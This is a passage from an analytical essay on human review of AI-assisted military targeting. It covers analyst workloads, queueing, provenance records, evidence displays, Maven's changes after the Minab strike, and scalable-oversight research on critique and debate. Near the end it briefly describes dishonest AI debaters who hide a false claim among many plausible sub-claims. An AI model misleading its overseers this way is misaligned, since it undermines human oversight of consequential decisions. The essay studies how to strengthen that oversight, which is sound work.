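The simplest solution is to give the approver access to the withheld material. This works when the approver's own country controls the clearance or compartment and there is time to grant access. But each extra reader makes a leak slightly more likely, and an ally cannot remove another state's national-only marking. Access also doesn't give a commander the skill to judge a raw intercept.

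A cleared proxy is someone who examines the hidden material for the approver. The Dutch cabinet has promised a version of this for future missions of this kind. A national approval team, with at least a lawyer and an intelligence specialist, will have to approve every strike, whereas a red card could only be used to block a strike. The team will be placed where the relevant information comes together, if partners allow it. Just Security's *The Netherlands Apologizes for Involvement in Hawija Airstrike* (2025) recommends that every state have at least a lawyer and staff who can verify the intelligence it receives.

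With a proxy, the approver gives up judging the evidence personally and has to trust somebody who may not be able to explain an objection. They should therefore agree on the questions beforehand:

- How many separate origins do the hidden reports have?
- When did someone last observe the fact that matters most?
- Does anything in the files contradict the nomination, or suggest that civilians are present?
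- Which files did the proxy ask for and not get?

The proxy also needs the right to answer "do not proceed" without giving a reason. An analyst who works for the agency that produced the report is a poor choice, however good their access. A claim that no record exists also needs checking. The Dutch defence ministry had told the commission that video filmed on the morning after the Hawija strike no longer existed. An addendum by the Commissie van Onderzoek Wapeninzet Hawija (2026) says the video turned up at a Dutch air base in March 2025, two months after the commission's original report.

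If no proxy can get in, the agency can describe the source without naming it, for example as "a person with direct access, who last saw the site this week and is not connected to the intercept". The approver then has most of what the probability calculation needs but has to trust the agency that it is true. Even a vague description can help an enemy identify the source. The informant from Hawija said that only a few ISIS members could enter the factory, one of them a blacksmith. If one of them had been a source, "a person with direct access" would have narrowed ISIS's suspects to those few.

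The last choice is to decline. This may mean losing a sound target, and the car bombs ISIS was making in Hawija often killed civilians too. Declining also may not protect the people near the target, because another country can fly the same mission on the same intelligence. The United States had the same light bombs as the Dutch and could have carried out the Hawija strike instead. A refusal is more likely to help those people if the officer records what information was missing and sends that record to whoever developed the target.

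An approver who goes ahead without any of this help should count all the hidden reports as one source until the agencies that hold them confirm that the sources are separate.

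## Working out how much time a real check takes

Every check a reviewer might make on the house by the mill takes time, including asking agencies whether their sources are separate, phoning the linguist and finding an older picture. A command that receives one such nomination a week can make all of these checks, but one that receives hundreds a day needs a great many analysts to do so. The number of analysts is fairly easy to estimate.

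### The tasks in an independent re-check

A real check requires someone who did not build the nomination to go back to the evidence and do six things. Nobody appears to have published timings for this work, so the minutes below are assumptions and apply to an experienced analyst with access to the necessary systems.

| Task | Fixed building, such as a depot | Man found through his phone |
|---|---|---|
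| Retrieve the sources and trace them to their origins | 30 min | 60 min |
| Compare the newest imagery with the imagery behind the label | 20 min | 20 min |
| Search other databases, no-strike lists and public maps for contrary records | 25 min | 40 min |
| Confirm what the building is, or who the man is | 15 min | 240 min |
| Estimate which civilians are present | 20 min | 210 min |
| Write up the result, including what is still unknown | 10 min | 30 min |
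| **Total** | **2 hours** | **10 hours** |

Only the identity task has anything like a measured time. The AI agents in the study by Thees and colleagues spent an average of 17 minutes on each Swiss volunteer. Identifying a man who may be hiding in a war zone is much harder, and four hours could easily be too short.

Real cases would vary a lot. Checking a fighter jet on a military runway in yesterday's picture might take ten minutes, and five minutes with a phone book might have prevented the strike on the embassy in Belgrade. The totals also leave out waiting. If another agency holds the older picture and answers the next morning, a two-hour check takes a day. The analyst can work on something else in the meantime, but adding analysts would not shorten the wait.

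### From hours to analysts

Checking 1,000 nominations in one day at two hours each takes 2,000 analyst-hours, or 250 analysts on eight-hour shifts. At 20 seconds each, one person can get through all 1,000 in five hours and 33 minutes.

| Time per nomination | Analysts for 1,000 a day | Analysts for 5,000 a day |
|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 1,250 | 6,250 |
| 2 hours | 250 | 1,250 |
| 30 minutes | 63 | 313 |
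| 20 seconds | 1 | 4 |

The 250 analysts are those at work on a given day, assuming they spend no time in meetings or at meals. If the war runs seven days a week and each analyst works five, the command needs 350 analysts to keep 250 on shift.

The daily volumes in the table come from the journalist Katrina Manson, as reported in GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026). She says Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before it included language models, and 5,000 with them. These figures describe the system's capacity, and no published figure suggests that US forces have struck anything like 5,000 targets in a day.

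The 20-second figure comes from Israeli intelligence officers, who told Abraham that they typically spent about that long on each person Lavender had marked in Gaza before authorising a strike. One said that he added nothing but a stamp of approval. The Israeli military replied that its rules require an independent examination of each target. That could also be true if somebody else had already done a long check and the 20 seconds covered only the final approval, but the officers described the 20 seconds as the whole review. GZERO Media's *What Israel's use of AI in Gaza revealed* reports that US officials who had analysed the Israeli approach told Manson it broke no laws of armed conflict but relied much more on automation than the United States ever had.

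### How many targets US forces struck in Iran

US forces hit more than 1,000 targets on the first day of the war, according to Defense One's *First 24 hours of Trump's war on Iran, by the numbers* (2026), which drew on military fact sheets. CENTCOM's later running totals were about 6,000 in *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet The First 13 Days* (2026), more than 11,000 in *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet The First 29 Days* (2026) and more than 13,000 in the *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026) of 6 April. The last two columns below are calculated from those totals, allowing two hours for each check.

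| Period | Targets struck | Average per day | Analysts needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 February | 1,000 | 1,000 | 250 |
| 1–12 March | 5,000 | 417 | 104 |
| 13–28 March | 5,000 | 313 | 78 |
| 29 March–6 April | 2,000 | 222 | 56 |

*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) puts the total at 13,000 targets after one month, but by CENTCOM's count US forces reached that number about a week later. The pace rose again at the end. *Epic Fury Quelled for Now, Objectives Accomplished, U.S. Forces Remain Ready* (U.S. Department of War, 2026) reports more than 800 strikes on the night before the ceasefire, enough work for 200 analysts. All these totals count only targets that US forces hit, and a reviewer would also have had to read the rejected nominations.

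An often-repeated figure for the first day of the Iran war is about 70 seconds per target. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, gave it in *AI, Drones, and the Iran War*, a Council on Foreign Relations panel held about three months into the war. Dividing 24 hours by 1,000 targets gives 86 seconds. More importantly, the result would be the time spent reviewing each target only if one person had reviewed them all, one at a time, that day. Staff had prepared many of the targets long before, and several people can review targets at once. Nobody outside the military knows how long the reviews took.

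### Who would do the checking

Finding 250 qualified people may be harder than paying for them. Jack Shanahan, the former head of Project Maven, told the same panel that he had struggled to revive targeting as a career while he was at the Pentagon. He thinks CENTCOM probably had too few targeting experts when the war began, and that the US military has too few everywhere. A command can't make up the shortage in a week by reassigning clerks, because the two hours in the table are for someone who already knows what a barracks looks like from above and which office to phone.

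The United States has also lost some of the people who specialised in the fifth task. The civilian-mapping programme that the Trump administration ended in 2025 had also called for in-depth analysis of the risks before an attack. Allam reports that the administration also lowered the level of authority needed to approve lethal force. This may have shortened the approval process, but it did not add reviewers.

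### Why the queue grows faster than the workload

A command that needs 250 analysts on average will fall behind if it has exactly 250, because nominations arrive in bursts and some checks take all day. Reviewers who are nearly always busy have little spare time to clear the backlog from a burst, and they cannot use an idle hour on a quiet morning to check nominations that have not yet arrived.

Suppose a team can do 100 checks a day and 50 extra nominations arrive at once. If the normal load is 80 a day, the team clears the extra work in two and a half days. At 95 a day it takes ten days, and at 101 the team never catches up.

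For one reviewer, queueing theory gives a simple formula. If u is the share of time the reviewer is busy, then:

average wait = average length of a check × u ÷ (1 − u)

The formula assumes that nominations arrive at random and that checks vary widely in length. The table is based on two-hour checks and round-the-clock work. It also shows the result for ten reviewers who share one queue.

| Share of time busy | Average wait, one reviewer | Average wait, ten reviewers |
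|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 hours | 1 minute |
| 80% | 8 hours | 25 minutes |
| 90% | 18 hours | 1.3 hours |
| 95% | 38 hours | 3.3 hours |
| 99% | 198 hours | 19 hours |

Ten specialists sharing one queue work much better than ten in separate offices with their own piles, because each nomination goes to whoever is free first. But even the shared queue gets about 15 times longer when the load rises from 90 to 99 per cent. A commander who sees reviewers idle for a fifth of their time may want to cut the team, but that idle time keeps the wait under half an hour. When the queue grows, reviewers can shorten it by checking less carefully, and nobody will notice from the number of completed forms.

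### The military case for tempo

A truck-mounted missile launcher can come out of a shed, fire and drive away within minutes. If every target needed a two-hour check, launchers like that would nearly always escape, and their missiles would hit people. According to Defense One, CENTCOM accused Iran of attacking airports and hotels in Gulf states and residential areas in Israel and Qatar during the first two days. Of the 13,000 targets that US forces struck, about 4,000 were dynamic. IANS's *13,000 strikes, 13 US troops killed in war with Iran* quotes General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, as saying that forces "immediately addressed" them. Shanahan told the panel that approval of a dynamic target can take less than ten minutes, which seems right for a launcher that is about to fire.

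Speed is useful against some fixed targets too. An air-defence site that survives the first night can shoot down a crew on the second.

Supporters of systems like Maven also argue that speed and care need not conflict, because automation gives analysts more time to think. Cukor estimated that analysts once spent 97 per cent of their time gathering data, so a target that took ten hours of work would have received 18 minutes of analysis. If software makes the gathering ten times faster, the whole job takes about 76 minutes. The command could then add a two-hour independent check and still finish in about three and a quarter hours, roughly three times as fast as before. Or it could keep the 18 minutes of analysis and process nearly eight times as many targets.

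### What commands did with the time they saved

The public evidence mostly points to the second choice. CSIS describes exercises in 2023 and 2024 in which about 20 people from the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using Maven, matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that had more than 2,000 staff. A cell of 20 working eight-hour shifts could do 80 two-hour checks a day if its members did nothing else. If the Army had kept one in eight of the people it no longer needed as reviewers, it would have had about 250 reviewers, enough for 1,000 checks a day. The comparison is rough, since many of the 2,000 did other jobs and an exercise is easier than a war, but CSIS presents the smaller staff as the achievement.

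The same corps gave Manson an unclassified demonstration of its decision process. She says in GZERO World's *AI Goes to War* (2026) that the process used to involve people at six points, and that with AI the corps removed them from three and limited them to supervising at a fourth. Some of those points may have been pure paperwork. Manson also describes an artillery targeter who began as a sceptic and ended up clicking "accept, accept, accept" with little idea why the software had flagged each target.

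There is less evidence about the Iran war itself. Bloomberg's sources said staff took minutes to finish target-list work that had once taken hours, and CENTCOM's commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, has said AI cut some processes from days and hours to seconds, according to Bateman and Manson. Neither account mentions anyone using the time saved for review. Manson cautions in Tech Policy Press' *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* that the 1,000 targets on the first day were not necessarily due to AI.

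Shanahan, who helped to build the system, used to say that automation would give targeteers and analysts more time for review. He told the panel he was no longer sure, "because the pressure has become so intense to do more". In his experience, about two weeks into any war, commanders have worked through the planned list and start asking for more targets. Something similar happened when the fighting resumed in July. Ynet's *CENTCOM chief urged halt to Hormuz strikes as targets ran out* (2026) relays an Axios report that Cooper told Washington a two-week campaign had used up most of its targets. A command that runs out of fixed targets in two weeks could have spread the strikes over three weeks and checked more of the targets.

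Time spent on review rarely makes the news, so some units may have used the extra hours well without it being reported. The military could show this by publishing review times from before and after Maven. Larry Lewis, the former Pentagon adviser, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for civilian-protection features in their AI tools and so don't get them. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, found that civilian harm rose when US forces first used AI for targeting in Somalia, and found no evidence that the software had reduced it, though those tools were crude by today's standards and other factors may have caused the increase.

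### Four choices when time is short

**Fixed targets can be vetted in advance.** Caine said that the opening strikes on Iran followed "months and in some cases years" of planning, according to IANS's *US reveals scale of multi-domain Iran strikes*. Ten analysts could give 1,000 buildings a two-hour check in 25 working days. The results would start to go out of date at once, so somebody would have to check them against fresh imagery just before the attack. At 20 minutes per building, that would take 42 people one day. Some of the work would be spent on buildings that nobody ever attacks, but this waste would be modest. Shanahan assumes that commanders approved the Minab site very quickly because it was already on the standing list. Being on that list should speed up approval only if the entry includes the date of a recent check.

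Suppose a command has 30 analysts and 1,000 nominations. Sorting them by risk at five minutes each takes 83 of the day's 240 analyst-hours, which leaves time for 78 full checks at two hours each. The most important decision is which 78 to check. A ranking that relied on the target's label would have put the school in Minab near the bottom, because it was labeled as part of a naval base. It is safer to rank by the age of the last observation, the distance to homes and public streets, and how far the case depends on a single source. AI checkers might do some of the sorting, and checking a random sample of the low-ranked targets would show whether the ranking works.

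The commander could cap approvals at the number of targets the analysts can fully check, which is 120 a day for the same 30 analysts. At that rate the 13,000 targets in Iran would have taken 108 days instead of 38, and no commander would accept that delay for launchers. The cap is more reasonable for factories, and it gives the command a reason to hire reviewers. Some days would hardly need a cap. Israel National News' *CENTCOM* (2026) reports that one wave of strikes in July hit about 140 targets, and Israel National News reported 90 in another. Thirty-five analysts could have checked the first wave in a day, and 23 could have checked the second.

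Every force accepts some targets unchecked, and this is sometimes right. The record should then show that the target was not checked, who accepted the risk, and why. Otherwise, a nomination that somebody glanced at for 20 seconds will later look the same as one that an analyst examined for two hours.

### Which targets a force can check

A full independent check is feasible for fixed targets that planners know about before a war. US forces struck about 9,000 targets in Iran, not counting 4,000 dynamic ones, and 50 analysts could have checked that many in 45 working days. Planners won't have known about all 9,000 beforehand, but the White House's breakdown in the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* includes 1,450 industrial targets, and factories don't move. Even if all 9,000 had first come up during the campaign, checking the average of 237 a day would have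 taken about 60 analysts on shift, plus some extra to keep the queue short.

There is only time for a partial check when a launcher is in the open. In a few minutes, a second person can confirm from a live picture that it is a launcher and look at what stands next to it. Analysts can do part of this check beforehand by mapping homes, schools and shelters around the places where launchers are likely to appear.

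People are the hardest targets to check, because checking a phone or a pattern of behaviour takes so long. A force can spend ten hours on each of a few dozen commanders, and it often has the time, since the decision is seldom urgent when analysts have followed a man for months. It can't do the same for the 37,000 people whom Lavender reportedly marked. Checking them all at ten hours each would take 100 analysts nearly two years, while one officer spending 20 seconds on each could finish in about five weeks.

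## Showing the evidence in the targeting software

In the assumed two-hour check of a building, retrieving the sources and tracing them to their origins takes half an hour. The same work takes an hour for a man found through his phone. Software could do most of it in seconds if it recorded where each piece of data came from while building the nomination, before matching and summarising removed those details.

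### Storing the trail

PROV, a format that the World Wide Web Consortium published in 2013, is a standard way to store such a trail. It has three kinds of item. Entities are things, such as a recording, a picture or a database entry. Activities are events that use or produce entities, such as a translation. Agents are the people, organisations or programs responsible for the activities. Links run from each product back to whatever it came from. The table shows the nomination of the house beside the mill in this form.

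| Thing | Activity that produced it | Agent | Things the activity used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recording of the March call | Interception | An ally's listening post | None |
| Translation, with the note on "boss" | Translation | Linguist | Recording |
| Phone records | Collection from the network | Signals unit | None |
| Commander's record, with the handset attached | Matching | Matching software, version 4.2 | Translation, phone records |
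| Video label, "command post" | Video review | Image analyst | Drone video, translation |
| Nomination | Summary | Language model, acting for a targeting officer | Commander's record, video label, old property record |

A program can follow the links back from the bottom row and find two routes to the March recording, one through the commander's record and one through the video label. It could then show the approver that the imagery and the intercept are partly the same evidence. Without the graph, a reviewer would learn this only by asking the image analyst.

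The table misses another overlap, though. The recording and the phone records come from the same handset, but nothing links them because nobody gave the handset its own entry. Software can find a shared origin only if somebody has recorded it, so a targeting system should have a separate entry for every handset, informant, map and detection model.

PROV also distinguishes between using something and deriving a result from it. A log can show that the image analyst opened the translation before labelling the video, but not whether the translation influenced the label, and the analyst may not know either. It is safer to treat anything the analyst opened beforehand as an influence until someone shows otherwise, although this still misses anything the analyst heard in informal conversation, which the log won't include.

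The record of where each detection came from also has to be kept when data moves from one company's software to another's. CSIS describes a Palantir example from March 2026 in which detections from an outside AI system entered Maven, where AI agents could answer questions about them in plain English. If such detections arrive without their history, the graph begins at the import, and an outside model's inference looks like an original observation.

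In *A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making*, Braga, Barbieri and colleagues (2026) propose a system for the Brazilian armed forces and suggest measuring the share of its recommendations that arrive with a complete chain of evidence back to their sources. They have not built a prototype, but any command could calculate this figure for the software it already has. A high share would show that reviewers can look at the evidence, but not that the evidence is good, since a nomination based on one rumour can have a complete chain.

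### Which inputs, and how they combine

A list of inputs does not show how the software combined them. If a villager had also reported seeing the commander at the house, the claim that he uses it would have three inputs: the call, the handset match and the villager's report. The software might accept either the villager's report alone or the call and the match together, or it might require all three. The list would be the same in both cases, but if the listening post withdrew the call, the claim would still be supported in the first case and not in the second.

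Green, Karvounarakis and Tannen (2007), in *Provenance Semirings*, showed how a database can keep this information as ordinary algebra. Multiplication joins inputs that a result needs together, and addition joins alternatives. With c for the call, m for the match and v for the villager, the two cases are:

- c × m + v
- c × m × v

Setting c to 0 leaves v in the first expression and 0 in the second. The same expressions can also give the claim's date. Inputs that are multiplied together take the oldest date among them, and inputs that are added take the newest. If the call is from March, the match from April and the villager's report from last week, the claim dates from last week under the first expression and from March under the second. A program could work out this date for every target on a list without needing a "last updated" field.

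The method suits database queries and fixed rules, but it fails when one of the steps is a neural network. If a detection model labelled the antenna on the roof, nearly every pixel in the picture contributed to the score, and so did the model's training pictures, through the weights it learned from them. No short expression can state that the label depended on a particular shape or shadow. The system can still store the picture, the model's version, the score and the threshold. A tester can then rerun the model with part of the picture covered and see whether the label disappears, which is useful but falls well short of explaining why the model applied the label.

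A rerun also requires the old model. CSIS reports that Anthropic's Claude had powered Maven's language functions up to 2026, when President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months. After such a change, an investigator can read an old summary but can't test the model that produced it unless somebody has kept a working copy.

Citations in a language model's summary have a related weakness. The cited document may support a sentence that the model produced from something else. This is a limited problem for a reviewer, who can still open the document and judge whether it supports the claim.

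### Breaking up "this is a military site"

The full graph for a real nomination could have hundreds of items, too many for an approver to use in ten minutes. Evidence decomposition gives a shorter view by splitting a conclusion into the smaller claims it depends on. For example, "This is a military site" combines claims about where the building is, who occupies it, what they do there and who else is inside. Each claim can have its own source, date, contrary evidence and gaps.

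The present display for the house by the mill has three icons and two lines:

> Probable command post of a local armed group; repeated visits by a known commander's phone. Confidence: 87%.

A display built from the smaller claims might look like this:

| Claim | Support, and when last observed | Evidence against | Not known |
|---|---|---|---|
| These are the coordinates of the house by the mill | Satellite picture, last week | None on two local maps | Nothing important |
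| An armed group uses the house | Property record, six years ago | One analyst thinks it is the mill's office | Who occupies it today |
| The phone is the commander's | Call in March; match score 0.62 | His brother scored 0.58 | Who carries it now |
| The phone was in the house | Mast record, last week | The mast serves the whole neighbourhood | Which building it was in |
| He directs attacks from there | Video label, last week, from an analyst who had read the call | "Boss" may mean an employer | What the people inside do |
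| No civilians are inside | One daytime drone search, two days ago | None detected | Who sleeps on the ground floor |

A line underneath could add that the evidence has two separate origins, a handset and a drone video, and that without the handset nothing connects the commander to the house. This version no longer shows the 87 per cent figure because nobody could say which claim it applied to.

Everything in the table was already in somebody's files, and an approver could read it in about two minutes. The approver can see that the claim about an armed group is six years old and ask for a newer observation, though the table doesn't settle whether to strike. For claims about buildings, the row should also open the newest picture beside the one the original label came from. Reviewers would then see the comparison by default. Albergotti described the common practice at the time of the Minab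 strike as relying on reviewers to notice an anomaly and ask for a closer look.

The person who chooses the claims can still leave out the one that is wrong. An officer who took the Belgrade street numbers for granted would have done so. A fixed question in every display, such as "How did we find these coordinates?", would probably have exposed that mistake. The table also takes work to fill in. A language model could draft it quickly, but the reviewer would then have one more AI output to check.

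### How much each source matters

An approver may also want to know which source carries the most weight. Software can show this in several ways, which produce different results when sources overlap.

In the earlier example of the house, 1 per cent of the buildings searched are command posts. The intercept, the phone records and the drone video would each multiply the odds by 10 on its own. The intercept and the phone records come from one handset, so together they multiply the odds by only 10. For simplicity, the example assumes that the image analyst never saw the translation, which makes the video independent. The correct odds are therefore 1/99 × 10 × 10, a probability of about 50 per cent.

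The software could show each source's likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. It could also remove one source at a time and report how the result changes. A third option is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for dividing the gains from cooperation. It averages what a source adds over every order in which the sources could arrive. The intercept raises the odds tenfold if it arrives before the phone records and not at all if it arrives after them. If each tenfold rise counts as one unit, the intercept's Shapley value is half a unit, or a factor of about 3.2.

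| Method | Intercept | Phone records | Drone video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood ratio | × 10 | × 10 | × 10 |
| Removing one source | No change | No change | Odds fall to a tenth |
| Shapley value | × 3.2 | × 3.2 | × 10 |

A reader who multiplies all the likelihood ratios gets a factor of 1,000 instead of 100, and a probability of 91 per cent instead of 50. Removing one source at a time makes the handset evidence look irrelevant, because one of its two copies always remains. Removing both copies lowers the probability from 50 to 9 per cent.

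The Shapley values multiply to the right total, but they split the handset's weight between its two reports. The more often other agencies repeat a source, the less each repetition seems to matter. With ten reports from the handset, each would have a factor of only about 1.26, and a reviewer looking for the biggest contributions would skip them all. An exact calculation also requires evaluating every combination of sources, which means 8 for three sources but more than a million for 20.

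These results assume that the software accounts for the overlap. If it treats the three sources as independent, all three methods will give each source a factor of 10, and the display will accurately show a wrong calculation. It is better to group the reports by origin first, using the provenance graph, and then show one weight for the handset and one for the video.

### Whether such displays help people catch errors

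More information on the screen doesn't necessarily lead to better decisions. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) asked people to judge whether reviews of beers and books were positive and to answer questions from a law school admission test, with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. Some people saw only the AI's answer and its confidence, while others also saw an explanation, such as highlighted words or a written argument. Each condition had about 100 people. The AI's help improved accuracy, but adding explanations didn't significantly improve it further. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong.

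Later reviews found much the same. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people working with an AI did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two working alone. Explanations from the AI made no significant difference.

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) thought people might ignore explanations because checking them was too much work. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, they ran five studies in which 731 people had to find the right exit from a maze with advice from a simulated AI. In hard mazes, people accepted fewer wrong answers when the AI also highlighted its route, because they could see where the route ran through a wall. In easy mazes the highlighting made no difference, since people could solve the maze about as quickly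 themselves. The benefit also depended on how hard the explanation was to follow, and people relied less on wrong answers when correct ones earned them more money.

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2024) argues from such results that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it helps a person verify the answer. Most explanations in the experiments it reviews describe what influenced the AI, which seldom shows whether the AI was right. By that standard, a display of source weights is a poor aid for an approver. Two dated pictures of the same building are much better, because anyone can see a new wall and a painted playground, just as anyone can see that a route runs through a wall of the maze.

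Two experiments from 2025 tested something closer to the table for the house by the mill. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people a language model's answers to factual questions. Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. People relied less on wrong answers when the answers came with sources or when the explanations contained inconsistencies. Researchers at Google DeepMind reported a similar result in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), where people checked factual claims with an AI assistant. People relied too much on the assistant when they saw its verdict, confidence and explanation. Their trust was better placed when they saw only the search results and evidence it had found.

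So a targeting display should probably show the evidence before the software's conclusion, or withhold the conclusion until the reviewer has looked at the evidence. This recommendation extrapolates from participants who were not officers, had little to lose, and could usually work out the right answer. An approver can check a wall in a photograph but has no comparable way to check that a phone is the commander's. For claims like that, a neat row with a source and a date could make the approver more confident without really helping them check the claim.

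### The changes to Maven after Minab

The US military has since taken some steps in this direction. After the school strike, Palantir worked with CENTCOM and the Pentagon office that runs Maven to make dozens of changes to the software, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, a September 2026 article based partly on Bloomberg's reporting. The software can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag anomalies and inconsistencies, and help analysts decide whether a building is used for military or civilian purposes. The military also added more open-source intelligence about civilian activity near targets and tightened its procedures for refreshing planned targets before a strike.

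Some of these changes extend what Maven already did. In March, Defense One (2026) described the system as cross-referencing public and classified sources, including the Defense Intelligence Agency's databases, to identify potential targets. But finding targets is a different task from looking for reasons to doubt them, even though the same public map can be used for both. The Decoder reported that some targeting experts proposed similar automatic checks against public maps after the strike.

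There are no public figures on how many errors the new flags catch. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 planned targets are civilian buildings, and that the software flags 80 per cent of those and 10 per cent of the rest. It would raise 107 flags, of which 8 would be right. At two hours each, 27 analysts could check all the flagged targets in a day, whereas checking every target would take 250. Two civilian buildings would still pass without a flag, and reviewers might look at them less carefully because the software had found nothing wrong.

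One stated limit of the changes is that Maven cannot correct outdated information in the military's authoritative databases. The restriction is sensible, because software that can edit target records could spread one mistake through thousands of them overnight. But Maven can therefore flag a building as a probable school while the official record still lists it as a naval facility, and any other system that draws on the record will repeat the old label. The analyst's 2019 note failed in the same way, because it was in one tool while the error stayed in the database.

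Maven could do more with a flag even without that permission. It could send a change request, with both pictures attached, to the organisation responsible for the entry, and block the target in every connected system until a named person answers. The published accounts don't show whether the new version does this.

### Whether anyone recorded the use of AI

Investigators need the same trail after a strike. On 2 February 2024, US aircraft attacked more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria in response to a drone attack that had killed three Americans in Jordan. Schuyler Moore, CENTCOM's chief technology officer, said later that month that machine learning had helped narrow down the targets, according to Bloomberg's *US Used AI to Help Find Middle East Targets for Airstrikes*. One strike in Iraq hit a parked car and killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student who was standing a few metres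 away. The military later accepted that it had killed him unintentionally, but its condolence letter to his family did not describe how the strike came about.

For their joint investigation, *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), Airwars and The Independent asked whether AI had caused the error. A CENTCOM spokesperson replied that an internal investigation had found "no indication that AI was used at any point in the targeting process", then said that the military had "no way of knowing whether this strike is one of the 85" that Moore had described.

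The two statements are compatible if the investigators had no record of AI use to find. Airwars has read hundreds of the military's civilian harm assessments and says the assessments have not examined the technology used to choose targets. The absence of any mention of AI would then not show whether it was used. It is also possible that CENTCOM has the logs and the spokesperson could not see them or did not want to discuss them. Newswav's *‘We want to use it for everything’*, a repost of The Independent's report, suggests only that the US may not be recording AI use in individual strikes.

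Even the official toll from that night is hard to link to a particular strike. The March investigation reports that the military admitted one civilian casualty. An earlier file, Airwars' *Civilian Casualties*, says the military admitted killing two civilians but did not specify whether they died in Iraq or Syria.

The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency now has a partial remedy, a standard disclosure for intelligence products that AI generates. Vice Admiral Whitworth, then its director, said in 2025 that the agency had created it because it used AI so routinely. The disclosure helps only if it stays attached when somebody copies the product's conclusion into a target folder. It also needs more detail than whether AI was used, since almost every nomination will soon involve AI at some stage.

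Shabibi (2026) reports in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* that during the 2019 American raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that people had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. Two farm labourers died and a third man, Barakat, lost an arm. The military rejected Barakat's claim, and Maven's part in the strike became public only years later. Maven had correctly detected a vehicle, but deciding that it was a threat was a separate step, and a record that said only "AI used" would not show who or what made that decision.

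Without such records, nobody outside the military can tell whether AI has made strikes safer or more dangerous. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) gives the figures behind Shabibi's article. In the two years before Maven's computer vision reached Somalia in December 2017, Airwars documented 64 alleged US strikes and at least 25 civilian deaths. In the following two years it documented 153 alleged strikes and at least 79 deaths, about a third more deaths per strike. But President Trump had loosened the rules for strikes in part of the country shortly before Maven arrived, and that could explain much of the rise. A log of which detections came from Maven, which version made them and what people did next would let investigators compare strikes with and without AI under the same rules.

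## Checking with AI help what people cannot verify alone

Better logs help investigators after a strike, but before one the approver still has to judge claims that even a good display can't make checkable, such as whether the phone near the mill is really the commander's. AI safety researchers study the general problem of how a person can supervise an AI system whose output they couldn't reliably judge unaided, which they call scalable oversight. They mostly have in mind future systems that are more capable than their supervisors. Approvers already face a similar problem, though usually because they can't get the evidence rather than because the software is more capable than they are.

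The main proposals rely on the idea that confirming a mistake is easier than finding it. Hardly anyone can spot the fault in a thousand lines of code, but many programmers can confirm it once someone points to the line. An AI system could therefore find mistakes for a person to confirm.

### Critics, debates and smaller questions

The simplest proposal is critique. One model produces an answer, a second model lists possible faults in the answer after being given the material behind it, and a person checks each fault before deciding. For the house by the mill, one listed fault might be that the phone mast serves the whole neighbourhood, so its record can't place the phone in the house. A reviewer could confirm that with one call to the signals unit.

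Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, tested whether critiques written by a model help people find flaws in summaries of stories and articles. Some of the summaries contained a flaw that the writer had planted. People working alone found the planted flaw 27 per cent of the time, and people who also saw eight critiques found it 45 per cent of the time. There was no time limit. The researchers also found signs that models could recognise a bad answer without being able to explain the fault, so a model's failure to explain a fault is weak evidence that an answer is sound.

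A critic can be wrong too, so a second proposal, debate, lets the other side answer. Two models argue for opposite answers over several rounds, and a judge picks one. The hope is that a lie is harder to defend than to refute. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) asked people questions about science-fiction stories they weren't allowed to read. The debaters had the full text and could quote from it, and software marked genuine quotations. Judges were right 88 per cent of the time after a debate, 78 per cent after questioning a single adviser who argued for an assigned answer, and 60 per cent with no help. In tests with AI judges, more persuasive debaters made the judge more accurate, but a more persuasive single adviser made the judge less accurate. A nomination with a well-written summary is much closer to the single adviser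 than to a debate.

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended the comparison to mathematics, coding, logic and images, using AI judges. Debate beat the single adviser on every task when the adviser was randomly assigned a side to argue. When judges could see the same material as the debaters, debate did not consistently beat judges answering without help.

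The third proposal splits a question into parts until each is small enough for a person to check. The table of six claims about the house is an example made by hand. In debate, the debaters do the splitting. Suppose one side claims that the commander directs attacks from the house, and the other disputes that his phone was ever inside. The first side cites the mast record, the second replies that the mast covers 300 other homes, and the judge now needs only a coverage map. *The Oversight Game* (2025) summarises the main mathematical result, that debate with optimal play lets a judge with limited computing time settle any question in PSPACE. Researchers believe this large class of problems includes many that such a judge could never solve alone.

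Real debaters don't play optimally. A dishonest debater can also split a false claim into so many plausible parts that nobody can find the false part in time. Prover-estimator debate, a later variant, is meant to prevent this, but its guarantees hold only under certain mathematical conditions.

### The results of 2025 and 2026

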